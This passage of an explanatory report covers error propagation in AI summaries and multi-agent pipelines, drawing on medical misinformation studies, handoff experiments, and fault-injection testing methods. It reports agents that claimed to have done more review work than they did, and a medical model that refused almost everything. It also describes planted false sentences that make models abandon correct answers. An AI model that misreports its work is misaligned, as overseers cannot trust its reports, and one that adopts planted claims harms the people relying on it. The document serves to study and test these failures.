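The AI summaries made the main reader's output worse, while copied text and templates mostly left it unchanged. When half the record was inserted text, the accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower with AI summaries than with copied snippets. The effect is modest, about half as large as the variation between repeated runs on the same record, but it was consistent. When a quarter of the record was inserted text, all seven readers wrote summaries less like the clinician's if that text was AI summaries than if it was copied.

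The cause was the content of the AI summaries, not their writing style. When Qwen reworded the copied notes but kept their content, the reader's summaries were about as good as with the originals. With the AI summaries in the record, the reader wrote longer summaries and made more claims that were missing from the clinician's version, but hardly more that contradicted it. The reader may have treated details as important because the AI summaries had repeated them, but the experiment did not test this.

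So copying, the main worry in human notes, did little harm to these readers. But each AI summary drew only on the original notes, never on an earlier AI summary as in a long pipeline, so the experiment could not show errors that build up from one round to the next.

### False advice in a discharge note

The diagnoses that Liu and colleagues added were tentative and often plausible. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested false claims in a study for *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. One was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet should drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. They also collected health myths from Reddit, and doctors wrote 300 short fictional cases containing a false claim.

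The models accepted the false claim in 31.7% of 158,000 neutrally worded prompts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for the discharge summaries and 8.9% for the social-media myths. Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine models, but the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reproduces text from *The Lancet*, gives the number as 20.

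Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which came out in 2024 and early 2025. Their results differed widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while a small version of Gemma 3 accepted 63.6%. Models with extra medical training generally did worse than general-purpose ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

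The fivefold gap between hospital notes and Reddit posts may not be due to the source alone, because the two sets contained different claims. The Reddit posts repeated popular health myths, and the models' training data probably included rebuttals of them. It could not have included rebuttals of the advice in the hospital notes, which researchers had just made up. A fair test of the source would put the same claim in both places.

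The task also differed from summarising. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives an example prompt in which a self-described senior clinician endorses the recommendation and asks whether the model considers it medically correct. A model writing a summary isn't asked this, and may not evaluate whether the advice is correct.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) varied the supposed source more systematically and tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered a multiple-choice medical question, then answered it again with one false sentence added in support of a wrong option. This design shows overrides directly, unlike the experiments with doctors.

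On average, the false sentence made models abandon 51.5% of their correct answers. In most of these cases they switched to the option the sentence supported, so random variation explains little of the effect. Sentences attributed to a guideline or hospital document succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% for plain statements with no source and 18.5% for claims attributed to a patient. The models gave much less weight to claims attributed to patients, but an official source added little to a plain statement, which is the form that messages between agents usually take.

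High accuracy on the original questions did little to keep models from giving up correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, answered 83.5% correctly but gave up 65.0% of those answers. GPT-5.4 answered 81.3% correctly and gave up 36.1%. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly more resistant and Gemini slightly less so.

The models did better when they saw competing claims. When every option came with one supporting sentence, including a true one for the right answer, they abandoned 18.7% of their right answers. The true sentence must explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that a single explanation is more dangerous than several conflicting ones.

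Some of the changed answers may have been defensible. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that the official answer was still correct in 84.3% of cases after the false sentence was added. Exam questions are also much shorter than patient records, and the false sentence was often the only extra information the model had.

### Errors in AI chart summaries

Researchers planted the errors in all these experiments, but AI summaries of ordinary records also contain errors. Many of these are about when something happened, how serious it was or how sure the doctors were.

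Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, used GPT-4o to write the one-sentence introduction that emergency doctors give for a patient, based on notes from an earlier hospital stay. In early trials, the model presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and assigned old test results to the current visit. Adding three similar cases to the prompt, each with a doctor's own sentence, greatly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports a related mistake, in which a summary gave the plan from a shift handover, to await laboratory results and psychiatric advice, as the final plan, although the doctors had since judged the patient safe to go home. Like the outdated plans in copied intensive-care notes, these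 statements had been true earlier.

Summaries can also change the severity of a condition. In Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors commented on summaries from a tool inside their hospital's record system. One doctor noticed that a summary listed the narrowing of a patient's aortic valve as moderate, although a heart specialist had assessed it as severe. The wording in the paper's discussion suggests the opposite change, but the doctor's comment is clear. The specialist's note also reviewed earlier heart scans, so the model may have picked up an older grade.

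Among the 147 summaries with written comments, the researchers recorded 46 instances of missing information and five of invented or erroneous information. Omissions are hard for the next reader to notice because nothing in the summary looks wrong. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could handle only a few thousand words at a time, so a newer model might leave out less.

*A prebill control plane for record integrity* (Smith and Judeh, 2026) describes how a summary can lose its meaning without saying anything false. In its fictional example, a patient develops a blood clot in the lung after a long flight while taking oral contraceptives. The summary shrinks to "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation", so the next clinician no longer sees what may have provoked the clot. The example illustrates the risk but does not measure how common it is. One of the two authors works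 for a company that provides documentation services.

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) measured how often language models drop qualifiers when they summarise medical records. Three models from 2025 wrote handoff summaries of 1,200 clinical documents. Among the findings that remained in the summaries, 38–42% lost the phrase that qualified them, so that "possible pneumonia" could become "pneumonia". Instructing the models not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones reduced the share to 24–29%. Recognising doubt was not the main difficulty, since one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right one of five certainty levels 78.4% of the time when asked to classify a phrase.

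This seems to contradict the findings of Liu and colleagues, whose readers had a similar instruction and almost never stated the added diagnosis as confirmed. Even when readers passed the diagnosis on, they stated it as confirmed less than 7% of the time. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. About a third of the phrases that Du and colleagues tracked were plain negatives such as "no evidence of", so their figures combine negatives with expressions of doubt. Their software also matched phrases against a fixed list, so it may have counted some reworded qualifiers as lost. Liu and colleagues tracked a single diagnosis that Qwen had worded as an open question, and used a language model to interpret the summaries. The true rate of lost qualifiers is therefore unclear, but an explicit instruction reduces the loss without eliminating it.

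Clinicians' edits suggest that AI drafts often sound too sure. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts of 62,811 note sections with the versions clinicians signed. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedging in 4,803 sections that had none and removed it entirely in 3,135. The most common single change was from "likely" to "possibly". However, the clinicians' wording was also longer, and the list of hedging terms included common words such as "or" and "if", so some of the increase may only reflect the extra length.

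Doctors' summaries also contain errors. In the study by Golchini and colleagues, emergency doctors rated GPT-4o's sentences 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy on average and doctors' sentences 3.40, without knowing who had written which. The comparison favours the model, because the reviewers checked both against the notes, whereas the original doctors had also seen the patient. In one case, the doctor and the model both stated as fact that the patient had a blood clot in a vein of the brain, which doctors had initially suspected but the final scan did not appear to show.

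### Where the medical comparison holds

A doctor reading a colleague's note is in a similar position to an agent reading an upstream message. Both are reading someone else's claim and can't see how its author reached it unless the text explains. A short, plain statement can influence both. A triage nurse's mention of heart failure was associated with fewer tests for blood clots, and one false sentence made models abandon correct answers. Information can also become outdated in both settings.

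Copying and pasting is a weaker comparison for how errors spread, because a clinician who pastes a paragraph keeps every word, including "suspected". A model usually writes a new sentence, and can change the certainty, date or severity. It can also add a reason that nobody gave. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a fictional patient whose diabetes medicine was increased because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. The AI summary attributed the increase to worsening blood sugar, although the follow-up blood test had not yet been done.

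Rewriting also makes a claim harder to trace. When Qwen reworded notes in a study by Liu and colleagues, the new version typically shared only about two-thirds of its words with the original, so the word-matching used to find copied text in hospital notes would miss much of the reused content.

However, a model that rewrites a record may drop an error that pasting would have kept. Every reader in the study by Liu and colleagues kept fewer than a third of the added diagnoses, but there is no sign that they were more likely to drop the incorrect ones. In the clinician's small sample, the main reader kept 7 of the 14 real overcalls and 3 of the 10 other additions.

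Clinicians can check a record against the patient. If it says COPD, a doctor can order a breathing test to get new evidence. A model that receives only the notes can detect conflicts between them but cannot determine which note is right. Some agents outside medicine can also gather new evidence, such as a coding agent that can run the program it inherited.

Few clinicians have time to reread years of notes, but an agent can open the original document in seconds if its designer has given it access. The experiments by Zhou, Zou and colleagues suggest that looking things up helps more than a warning. On a set of especially hard questions, access to web search cut the share of right answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned from 81.5% to 16.1%. A smaller Gemini model with the same tools still abandoned 40.7%. In a separate test on other questions, warning models that the added information might be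 false lowered the share by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

Rereading the source can correct only errors made after it was written. An agent that opened the heart specialist's note would find that the valve disease was severe. But opening the discharge papers of the young woman with the weak leg would help little, because they barely mention the explanation her specialists thought more likely.

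## Testing whether a downstream model re-examines what it receives

Giving an agent access to the source helps only if the agent relies on it. A downstream model can have the right document in its prompt, quote the right line, and still give the wrong answer it received from upstream. A tester who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the upstream message misled the model or the model would have answered incorrectly without it.

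Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, separated these cases at a single handoff. An upstream model worked on a question and passed on its reasoning and a draft answer. The downstream model received both, along with evidence sufficient to answer the question, and gave the final answer. The researchers kept the question and the evidence fixed and varied only the message:

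- They hid it, by putting a placeholder such as "N/A" where the reasoning and answer would go.
- They showed it as the upstream model had written it.
- They reversed it. Another model rewrote the reasoning to reach a different conclusion, so that a right answer became wrong or a wrong one right, while keeping the format and most of the cited facts.

Of the 750 tasks, 600 were questions about text passages and 150 were requests for a database query. Most of the questions required combining several facts. Five models took the downstream role: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, also wrote the upstream messages in the main experiment. Its drafts were wrong for 13% of the questions in one set and for 61% of the database requests.

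### The value of a message

*Message value* is the downstream model's accuracy with the message minus its accuracy without it. When every answer is simply right or wrong, this is the same as

message value = (answers gained − answers lost) ÷ number of tasks

An answer is gained if the model gets it right only with the message, and lost if the model gets it right only without the message.

A reader who is free to ignore messages should not do worse on average when it receives them. Suppose a reader gets 70 of 100 questions right from the evidence alone. When messages arrive, the reader can still discard them all and score 70, so the best way of using them cannot score less. This is a basic result in the theory of the value of information, which goes back to work by David Blackwell and Ronald Howard in the 1950s and 1960s. A negative message value therefore means that the reader gives the messages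 more weight than they deserve. A single lost answer does not prove poor judgement, because a reader who sensibly trusts a reliable source will sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one.

For models that had the evidence, message value averaged −0.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This average combines large effects in both directions. On the 150 database queries, GPT-4o mini gained 14 answers and lost 12, for a message value of +1.3 points, while Kimi K2.6 gained six and lost 24, for −12 points. Across 20 combinations of model and task, message value was significantly negative in 13 and positive in four, but only six of the 13 remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

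The researchers also ran every task without the evidence passages. On HotpotQA, one of the question sets, the message then raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 33.1% to 67.4%. With the passages, the message lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 67.2%. The passages therefore added about 40 points when the model had no message and nothing when it had one. The pattern was nearly the same on the other three question sets, where the passages added less than two points once the model had the message. Some overlap is natural because the messages quoted facts from the passages, but on HotpotQA the model did better with the passages alone than with both.

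### How often right answers gave way

Gong and colleagues counted an answer as one the model could get right alone if it did so in at least two of three runs without the message. Across all models and tasks, there were 2,667 such answers, and the models got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong when they saw the message. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate on the database queries, where it got 24 of 75 such answers (32%) wrong.

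These rates understate the danger of a wrong message because they also cover tasks on which the message was right. Where the researchers could match losses to drafts, 90% of the losses followed a wrong draft. GPT-4o mini received 92 wrong drafts of database queries. It would have written a correct query for 17 of those tasks on its own, but it got 11 of the 17 wrong when given the drafts.

When the models lost an answer, it was usually because they adopted the specific wrong answer in the message, and rarely because of general confusion. In an audit of 82 losses, mostly on HotpotQA, the final answer matched that wrong answer 77 times (94%). If each question had five plausible wrong answers, chance would produce a match about 20% of the time.

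Correct messages helped, as GPT-4o mini's accuracy on two of the question sets shows. The second set, MuSiQue, is the harder one.

| Accuracy (%) | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, draft right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA, draft wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| MuSiQue, draft right | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |
| MuSiQue, draft wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |

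The tests with reversed messages show that the downstream model's answer tends to follow the message's conclusion. When the researchers changed a correct HotpotQA draft into a wrong one, the model's accuracy fell 34 points below its accuracy with no message.

A full reversal changes both the reasoning and the conclusion. In a stricter version, the researchers took correct messages and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it, so the reasoning still pointed to the right answer. On the two question sets, this edit caused GPT-4o mini to lose 21 of 129 answers, DeepSeek-V3.2 to lose 23 of 131, and Kimi K2.6 to lose only five of 132. On the database task, the three models together lost one of 113. Kimi is evidently fairly robust to a wrong conclusion without supporting reasoning, yet it lost many database answers when given real drafts, in which the analysis and the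 query supported each other.

Better downstream models were not safer. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions, GPT-4o mini answered 67 of 120 correctly alone. With the messages, it got one of those wrong but answered 29 more correctly. GLM-5 answered 100 correctly alone, but with the messages it got nine of those wrong and only two more right. A strong model that reads a weaker model's drafts can lose many correct answers and has few wrong ones to fix.

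A stronger upstream model writes fewer wrong drafts, but those drafts can still lower the downstream model's accuracy. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the messages for MuSiQue, its wrong drafts lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions that the downstream model could answer alone. On the 69 questions that it could not answer alone, they raised accuracy by 19.1 points. In most cases where a wrong draft helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and the downstream model picked it out.

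### Which changes to the prompt helped

Gong and colleagues tested the effect of warning the downstream model about the source. They used HotpotQA questions that the model could answer alone and for which the draft was wrong. The table shows how many right answers each model lost.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini (of 64) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (of 64) | Kimi K2.6 (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
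| Draft by "a teammate" | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Draft by "an unverified tool" | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Draft with no source named | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Teammate's draft, with an instruction that the evidence takes precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

Neither the label nor the instruction made a detectable difference. Kimi lost too few answers for a fair comparison, but for the other two models the data mostly rule out differences of more than five points. The database task is further evidence against relying on such wording, because it had the highest rate of lost answers even though its prompt included, for every model, a warning that the draft might be wrong and an instruction to correct it if needed.

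Labels do matter in some settings. The models in *MedMisBench* discounted claims attributed to a patient, and Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that four open-weight models were more likely to choose an answer endorsed by an authority, whether or not it was right. "Patient" and "expert" may have more effect than "unverified" because they indicate something about the source's competence, whereas "unverified" describes nearly everything a model reads.

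Letting the model answer first did not help either. The researchers recorded its answer from the evidence alone before showing it the message. On all four question sets, the model still benefited from correct messages but also still gave way to wrong ones. This counts against anchoring as the explanation, since the wrong answer now came second. It also casts doubt, at least for language models, on the remedy Ly and colleagues suggested for doctors, which was to see the symptoms before any diagnosis.

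To test whether any second look makes a model change some answers at random, the researchers gave two groups of runs the same instruction to review an answer but showed a message to only one group. On HotpotQA questions with a wrong draft, the message turned 47 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right across three models. If the changes were random, they would be about equally common in both directions.

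On the same 200 questions, DeepSeek lost nine answers in this experiment, compared with 18 in the main one, and Kimi lost four, compared with 19. The size of the effect evidently depends on how the prompt is laid out, so a rate published for one pipeline is a poor guide to the rate in another.

Step-by-step reasoning worked well for the stronger models when the researchers had reversed the upstream message. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek's override rate fell from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. It brought no reliable improvement on the same questions when the upstream model had made the mistake itself, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 15% to 32%. Kimi did improve on MuSiQue, but it still gave up about half of the answers it could have got right. The upstream model's own mistakes may be more persuasive than planted ones because they come with the reasoning that misled it. A test that uses only planted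 errors could therefore make a downstream model look more careful than it is.

DeepSeek and Kimi cited the relevant evidence in their written reasoning in nearly all of the 60 overrides that two annotators examined, so these failures were not caused by overlooked evidence. One question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. DeepSeek wrote that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but then chose Wang too "for consistency". In another case, the evidence listed two Birmingham City victories over Aston Villa, and DeepSeek quoted only the earlier one, which matched the wrong draft. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 usually wrote no real reasoning in such cases, even though they were prompted to.

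Gong and colleagues got the largest improvement of the variants they tried by adding a sentence that identified a conflict between the upstream answer and a particular piece of evidence, which they quoted. The improvement was statistically significant on both the database queries and MuSiQue. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped less. A sentence that pointed to a made-up conflict did not help at all, so the improvement came from the specific information and not from extra caution.

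To write that sentence, the researchers had to know which drafts were wrong and why. A working pipeline lacks this information. If it removes messages it flags as suspect, it will also discard correct ones, so removal helps only when the flagging is accurate enough.

The experiments have two other limits. The evidence was always complete and relevant, which is rarely true of what a search tool returns. Every task also had a short answer that a program could mark right or wrong, so the results may not carry over to a written report.

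### Conformity and self-correction

Solomon Asch found a similar effect in people in 1951. Participants who heard a whole group give a plainly wrong answer went along with it about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses that figure as a human baseline and shows each model seven peers who all give the same wrong answer. The match with Kimi's 32% is a coincidence, since Asch's participants faced a unanimous group and Kimi read one draft.

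Studies of conformity in language models usually simulate a group of peers. Qu and colleagues had models answer questions from seven datasets, then showed them the answers of simulated peers. Agreement among the peers misled models that had been right much more easily than it corrected models that had been wrong. In Gong and colleagues' data, by contrast, weaker models often gained more from the messages than they lost. The upstream drafts in that data contained reasoning, and the weaker models had more mistakes to fix.

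Other work supports two of Gong and colleagues' findings. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), models that abandoned a correct answer mostly switched to the one their peers had named, not to the other options. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) concludes that most of the conformity measured in such tests does not depend on having a speaker, which fits the finding that relabelling the draft changed nothing.

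The first of these papers also measures what models lose when they are made more stubborn. *Resistance* is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and *receptivity* is how often it accepts a right answer from peers after making a mistake. The paper finds that the remedies it studied trade one off against the other. Anthropic's study of groups of Claude agents, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), seems to have met the same difficulty. According to a Chinese summary of the study, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), making the agents more sceptical suppressed correct objections, while making them more open left them easier to manipulate. When the agents each held part of the information, the best accuracy was about 85%, lower than a single agent achieved with all of it.

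A prompt that stops a model from accepting wrong messages may also make it reject correct ones, and the model would still pass a handoff test that contains only wrong messages.

Research on self-correction addresses the related question of whether a model notices its own mistakes. By 2024, Huang and colleagues had found that models without outside feedback tended to make their answers worse when they tried to correct them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they could correct the same errors when they came from elsewhere. The paper puts this "blind spot" at 64.5% on average. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which discusses the same result for fourteen open models, reports that adding the word "Wait" to the output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests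 that the models could find the errors but did not check for them unprompted.

A model may be more willing to correct another's error than its own. This could be an argument for handoffs, because a second agent receives the first one's mistake as someone else's work. But Gong and colleagues' results suggest the advantage is limited. The second agent may still accept many errors, especially when its task is to finish the work rather than look for faults.

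### Evidence on the strongest models

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Gong and colleagues did not test. Unlike Gong and colleagues, they used program code as the inherited material. They gave ten models series of 20 programming requests drawn from the histories of 140 real projects. Each request started a new conversation, but the code carried over from the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, and the models never learned the results.

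The agents rarely repaired mistakes they inherited this way. After a request introduced failing tests, GPT-6 Astra fixed 12% of them during the next request, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models, fixed 30%. If GPT-6 Astra had kept fixing 12% of the remaining failures at each request, it would have repaired about 72% within ten requests. But the ten models eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of failing tests. Most repairs therefore seem to happen almost immediately, probably because some mistakes are easy to notice and the rest stay hidden.

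Because the models had not been asked to look for earlier mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta ran a second experiment in which reviewing was the only task. Each model judged 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, without knowing who had written them. On average, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

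The wrong code in this experiment was unusually hard to recognise because it came from runs in which an agent had already tested its work and declared it finished. Models would presumably do better on a random sample of mistakes, but the mistakes that reach a reviewer in a pipeline are often the ones that earlier checks missed. Language models wrote the descriptions of what the code should do, and no person has reviewed them yet, so a few of the programs counted as wrong may be reasonable interpretations of an unclear description.

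As in the study by Gong and colleagues, specific information helped most. The agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes in one attempt when told only that their work had failed a check, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. In a variant where the agent kept one conversation throughout, it repaired a third to a half of its mistakes when told only that its work had failed. For two of the models, naming the failing test once led to about as many repairs as three rounds of repeating that the work was wrong.

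Testing whether a model has checked something is more reliable than asking it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had agents review large collections of files and write a short brief. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left 128 of these reviews incomplete, and in 87 of those (68%) they explicitly claimed to have done more than they had.

Capable models can nevertheless reach conclusions that contradict an expert's. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave models research-level calculations in theoretical physics and compared the results with specialists' solutions. They at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected version. In the final count, Astra failed only one problem when working with its full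 set of resources.

The physics result resembles the condition in which Gong and colleagues hid the message. Nothing indicates that Astra saw the specialists' solutions or had to reject a claim it was given. People discovered the disagreement by comparing Astra's independent answer with the specialists' answer. If Astra had received a flawed solution as its starting point, it might have found the flaw or followed it.

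On less well-defined work, the leading models often fail to question their own results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and judges them by the same standards as human work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for an employee. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, whereas a model that defers to a message trusts its input too much. A downstream model can make either error, and only a test of the particular handoff shows which is more common there.

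### A test for one handoff

The following version of Gong and colleagues' method needs only saved inputs, known answers and the ability to rerun one step.

1. Collect real cases from the handoff and establish the right answer to each one. Save the upstream message and the evidence that the downstream model had. Include cases in which the upstream agent made its own mistakes, because planted errors may be easier to reject.
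2. Run the downstream step three times on each case with "N/A" in place of the message and everything else unchanged. Count the case as solvable if at least two of the three answers are right.
3. Run the step again with the original message. Count the answers lost among the solvable cases and the answers gained among the others, and keep separate counts for right and wrong messages.
4. Take the solvable cases with a right message, change the message's final answer to a plausible wrong one, and run them again. If the model's answers change too, it is following the conclusion over its own evidence.
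5. Read the lost answers. If they match the wrong answers in the messages, the model is adopting upstream claims. If they don't, the prompt may be confusing it in some other way.
6. After any change to the prompt, repeat the whole test, including the cases with right messages, to see whether the model has become more discerning or only more stubborn.

The most important number is the share of solvable cases the downstream model loses when the message was wrong, and measuring it takes more cases than one might expect. If a model loses none of 20 such cases, its true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If it loses none of 60, the upper limit is about 5%. When the upstream agent is right 90% of the time and the downstream model can solve 80% of the cases with wrong messages, finding 60 of them takes about 750 saved handoffs. A team with fewer handoffs can add planted errors,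 provided it reports results for real and planted errors separately.

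## Mapping a pipeline and measuring how far errors spread

Testing one handoff shows how one model treats the messages it receives, but a pipeline may have dozens of handoffs, and the same wrong figure can reach the final output by more than one route. To see how far an error can travel, a tester first maps which steps pass information to which, then plants known errors and traces them through the pipeline.

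### Drawing the map

The map lists every handoff and notes whether each step has access to the original sources. In the pipeline that wrote about Boeing's costs, for example, only the researcher might be able to open the company's filings.

| Step | Receives | Can open the filings? | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Filings | Yes | Figures against the original tables |
| Analyst | Researcher's notes | No | Its own arithmetic |
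| Writer | Analyst's growth rates | No | Whether the text fits the analysis |
| Reviewer | Draft report | No | Whether the draft is consistent |

Only the researcher could check the $71.2 billion figure against the filings and discover that it is wrong. Adding a second reviewer would not change that unless that reviewer could open the filings too.

Some handoffs are easy to miss because nobody designed them as handoffs. An agent may read shared memory that another agent wrote days ago, or continue from a summary of its own earlier conversation. The plan that assigns each agent its task is also a handoff, and an error in the plan reaches every agent that follows it.

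Inputs that several agents share are worth marking separately on a pipeline map. Yu and colleagues planted errors in six workflows in which Qwen models answered questions from HotpotQA. Errors in shared material lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points, probably because the other agents still had the correct text. In one workflow, where the agents exchanged messages in a mesh, an error in shared material cut accuracy from 38% to 8%.

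### Where pipelines fail

Nobody can plant every kind of error at every handoff, so it helps to know where pipelines tend to fail. The best-known study is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented at NeurIPS 2025. They collected more than 1,600 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. They derived a list of 14 failure types, called MAST, from a close reading of 150 traces, and used a language model to label a larger number.

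The types fall into three groups. *System design issues* include tasks with no rule for when to stop and agents that depart from their assigned role. *Inter-agent misalignment* covers breakdowns between agents, such as one ignoring what another told it. *Task verification* failures are missing or incorrect checks. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the groups accounted for 42%, 37% and 21% of failures in an earlier version of the study with just over 200 traces. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links each group to a place a builder can intervene: the instructions to each agent, the handoffs, and the criteria for accepting the final output.

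The most common failures are not necessarily the most harmful. Blair Hayes, writing for the news site Forkast, lists the three most frequent types as repeated steps (15.7%), actions that do not match the agent's reasoning (13.2%) and not knowing when to stop (12.4%). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list of failure types to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs, but also in 59% of its successful ones. Incorrect verification was much more closely associated with failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. This association is partly true by definition, since a check that approves a wrong answer is itself incorrect.

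*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in a chain of agents forecasting a prediction market's outcome. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the upstream evidence had any substance.

The Berkeley study compared models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and Code Llama families. These are all old now, so the percentages are a poor guide to current pipelines. Its list of failure types should stay useful for longer, and Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), from the Berkeley team, have since used it with IBM to analyse agents that handle IT incidents. But the list does not fit every design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that it came from systems in which agents share a workspace and a coordinator. Where each agent keeps a private context, some of the listed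 failures cannot occur and new ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs.

A team can get a rough picture of its pipeline from relatively few failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 categories with 26 finer labels. Random samples of 50 runs were enough to find all 11 categories and about 81% of the finer labels. Sycophancy, misread tool output and refusal to revise an answer were among the labels that took longest to appear. These matter a great deal for inherited errors, and a team that only reads past failures could easily miss them.

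### Planting errors and comparing twins

Engineers have long tested computer systems by breaking them on purpose. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix, whose "Simian Army" software caused failures in the company's running services to test whether they would keep working. Deliberately adding errors, or *error injection*, has another advantage for testing agents because the tester knows what went wrong. This is otherwise hard to establish. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that wrong runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models asked to explain a failure may disagree about its cause.

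The procedure needs saved runs and the ability to restart a pipeline partway through:

1. Choose a handoff on the map and save everything that passes through it, along with the settings of the later steps.
2. Plant one known error in the message, such as $71.2 billion in place of $63.1 billion, and run the remaining steps.
3. Run the same steps with the original message. This is the *untouched twin*. A second untouched run shows how much the output varies by chance.
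4. At every later handoff, record whether the error is still there, perhaps in another form, or whether a step omitted or corrected it. Note any true statements that disappeared as well.
5. Repeat this with other errors and at other handoffs. Include real mistakes from past runs.

The twin run, which has no planted error, does not have to be correct, because the comparison shows only what the planted error changed. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that plants faults in model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and records matching logs for both runs. The tool does not yet compare the logs automatically, so someone still has to read them.

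Suppose a tester plants 60 wrong figures in the researcher's notes, one per run. The analyst's output contains 54 of them, either directly or in growth rates computed from them. The writer's draft and the final report each contain 27. The *survival rate*, the share of known errors still present in the final output, is 27 out of 60, or 45%. With 60 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 58%. Half the errors that reached the writer disappeared there, but that doesn't make the writer a good safeguard if it corrected only two and omitted the other 25 to save space. It would probably have omitted true figures just as readily, which the untouched twins would show.

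*From Spark to Fire* (2026) instead measures the share of agents that have adopted the planted error after each message. In chains, this share rose in steps as the error moved from one agent to the next. But the error was planted in the first agent's system-level instructions, which an agent has more reason to follow than another agent's notes, so an ordinary mistake might spread less.

An error can survive even if the agent never saw contrary evidence. *SSCBench* (2026), which covers 1,191 runs with planted faults, concludes that an agent ignored such evidence only if valid evidence became visible to it before it first used the false fact. The map shows only which agents can open the sources, so the tester also needs a log of whether and when each agent with access opened them. Without that log, the tester can't tell whether an agent failed to look up the evidence or saw it and didn't believe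 it, and these failures need different remedies.

### Predicting the spread from single steps

Testing everything this way in a pipeline with ten handoffs and five kinds of error, with 60 examples of each error at each handoff, takes 3,000 runs, plus the twins. Yu and colleagues developed REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a method that measures how each agent responds to a disturbance and uses those measurements to calculate the effect on the whole system.

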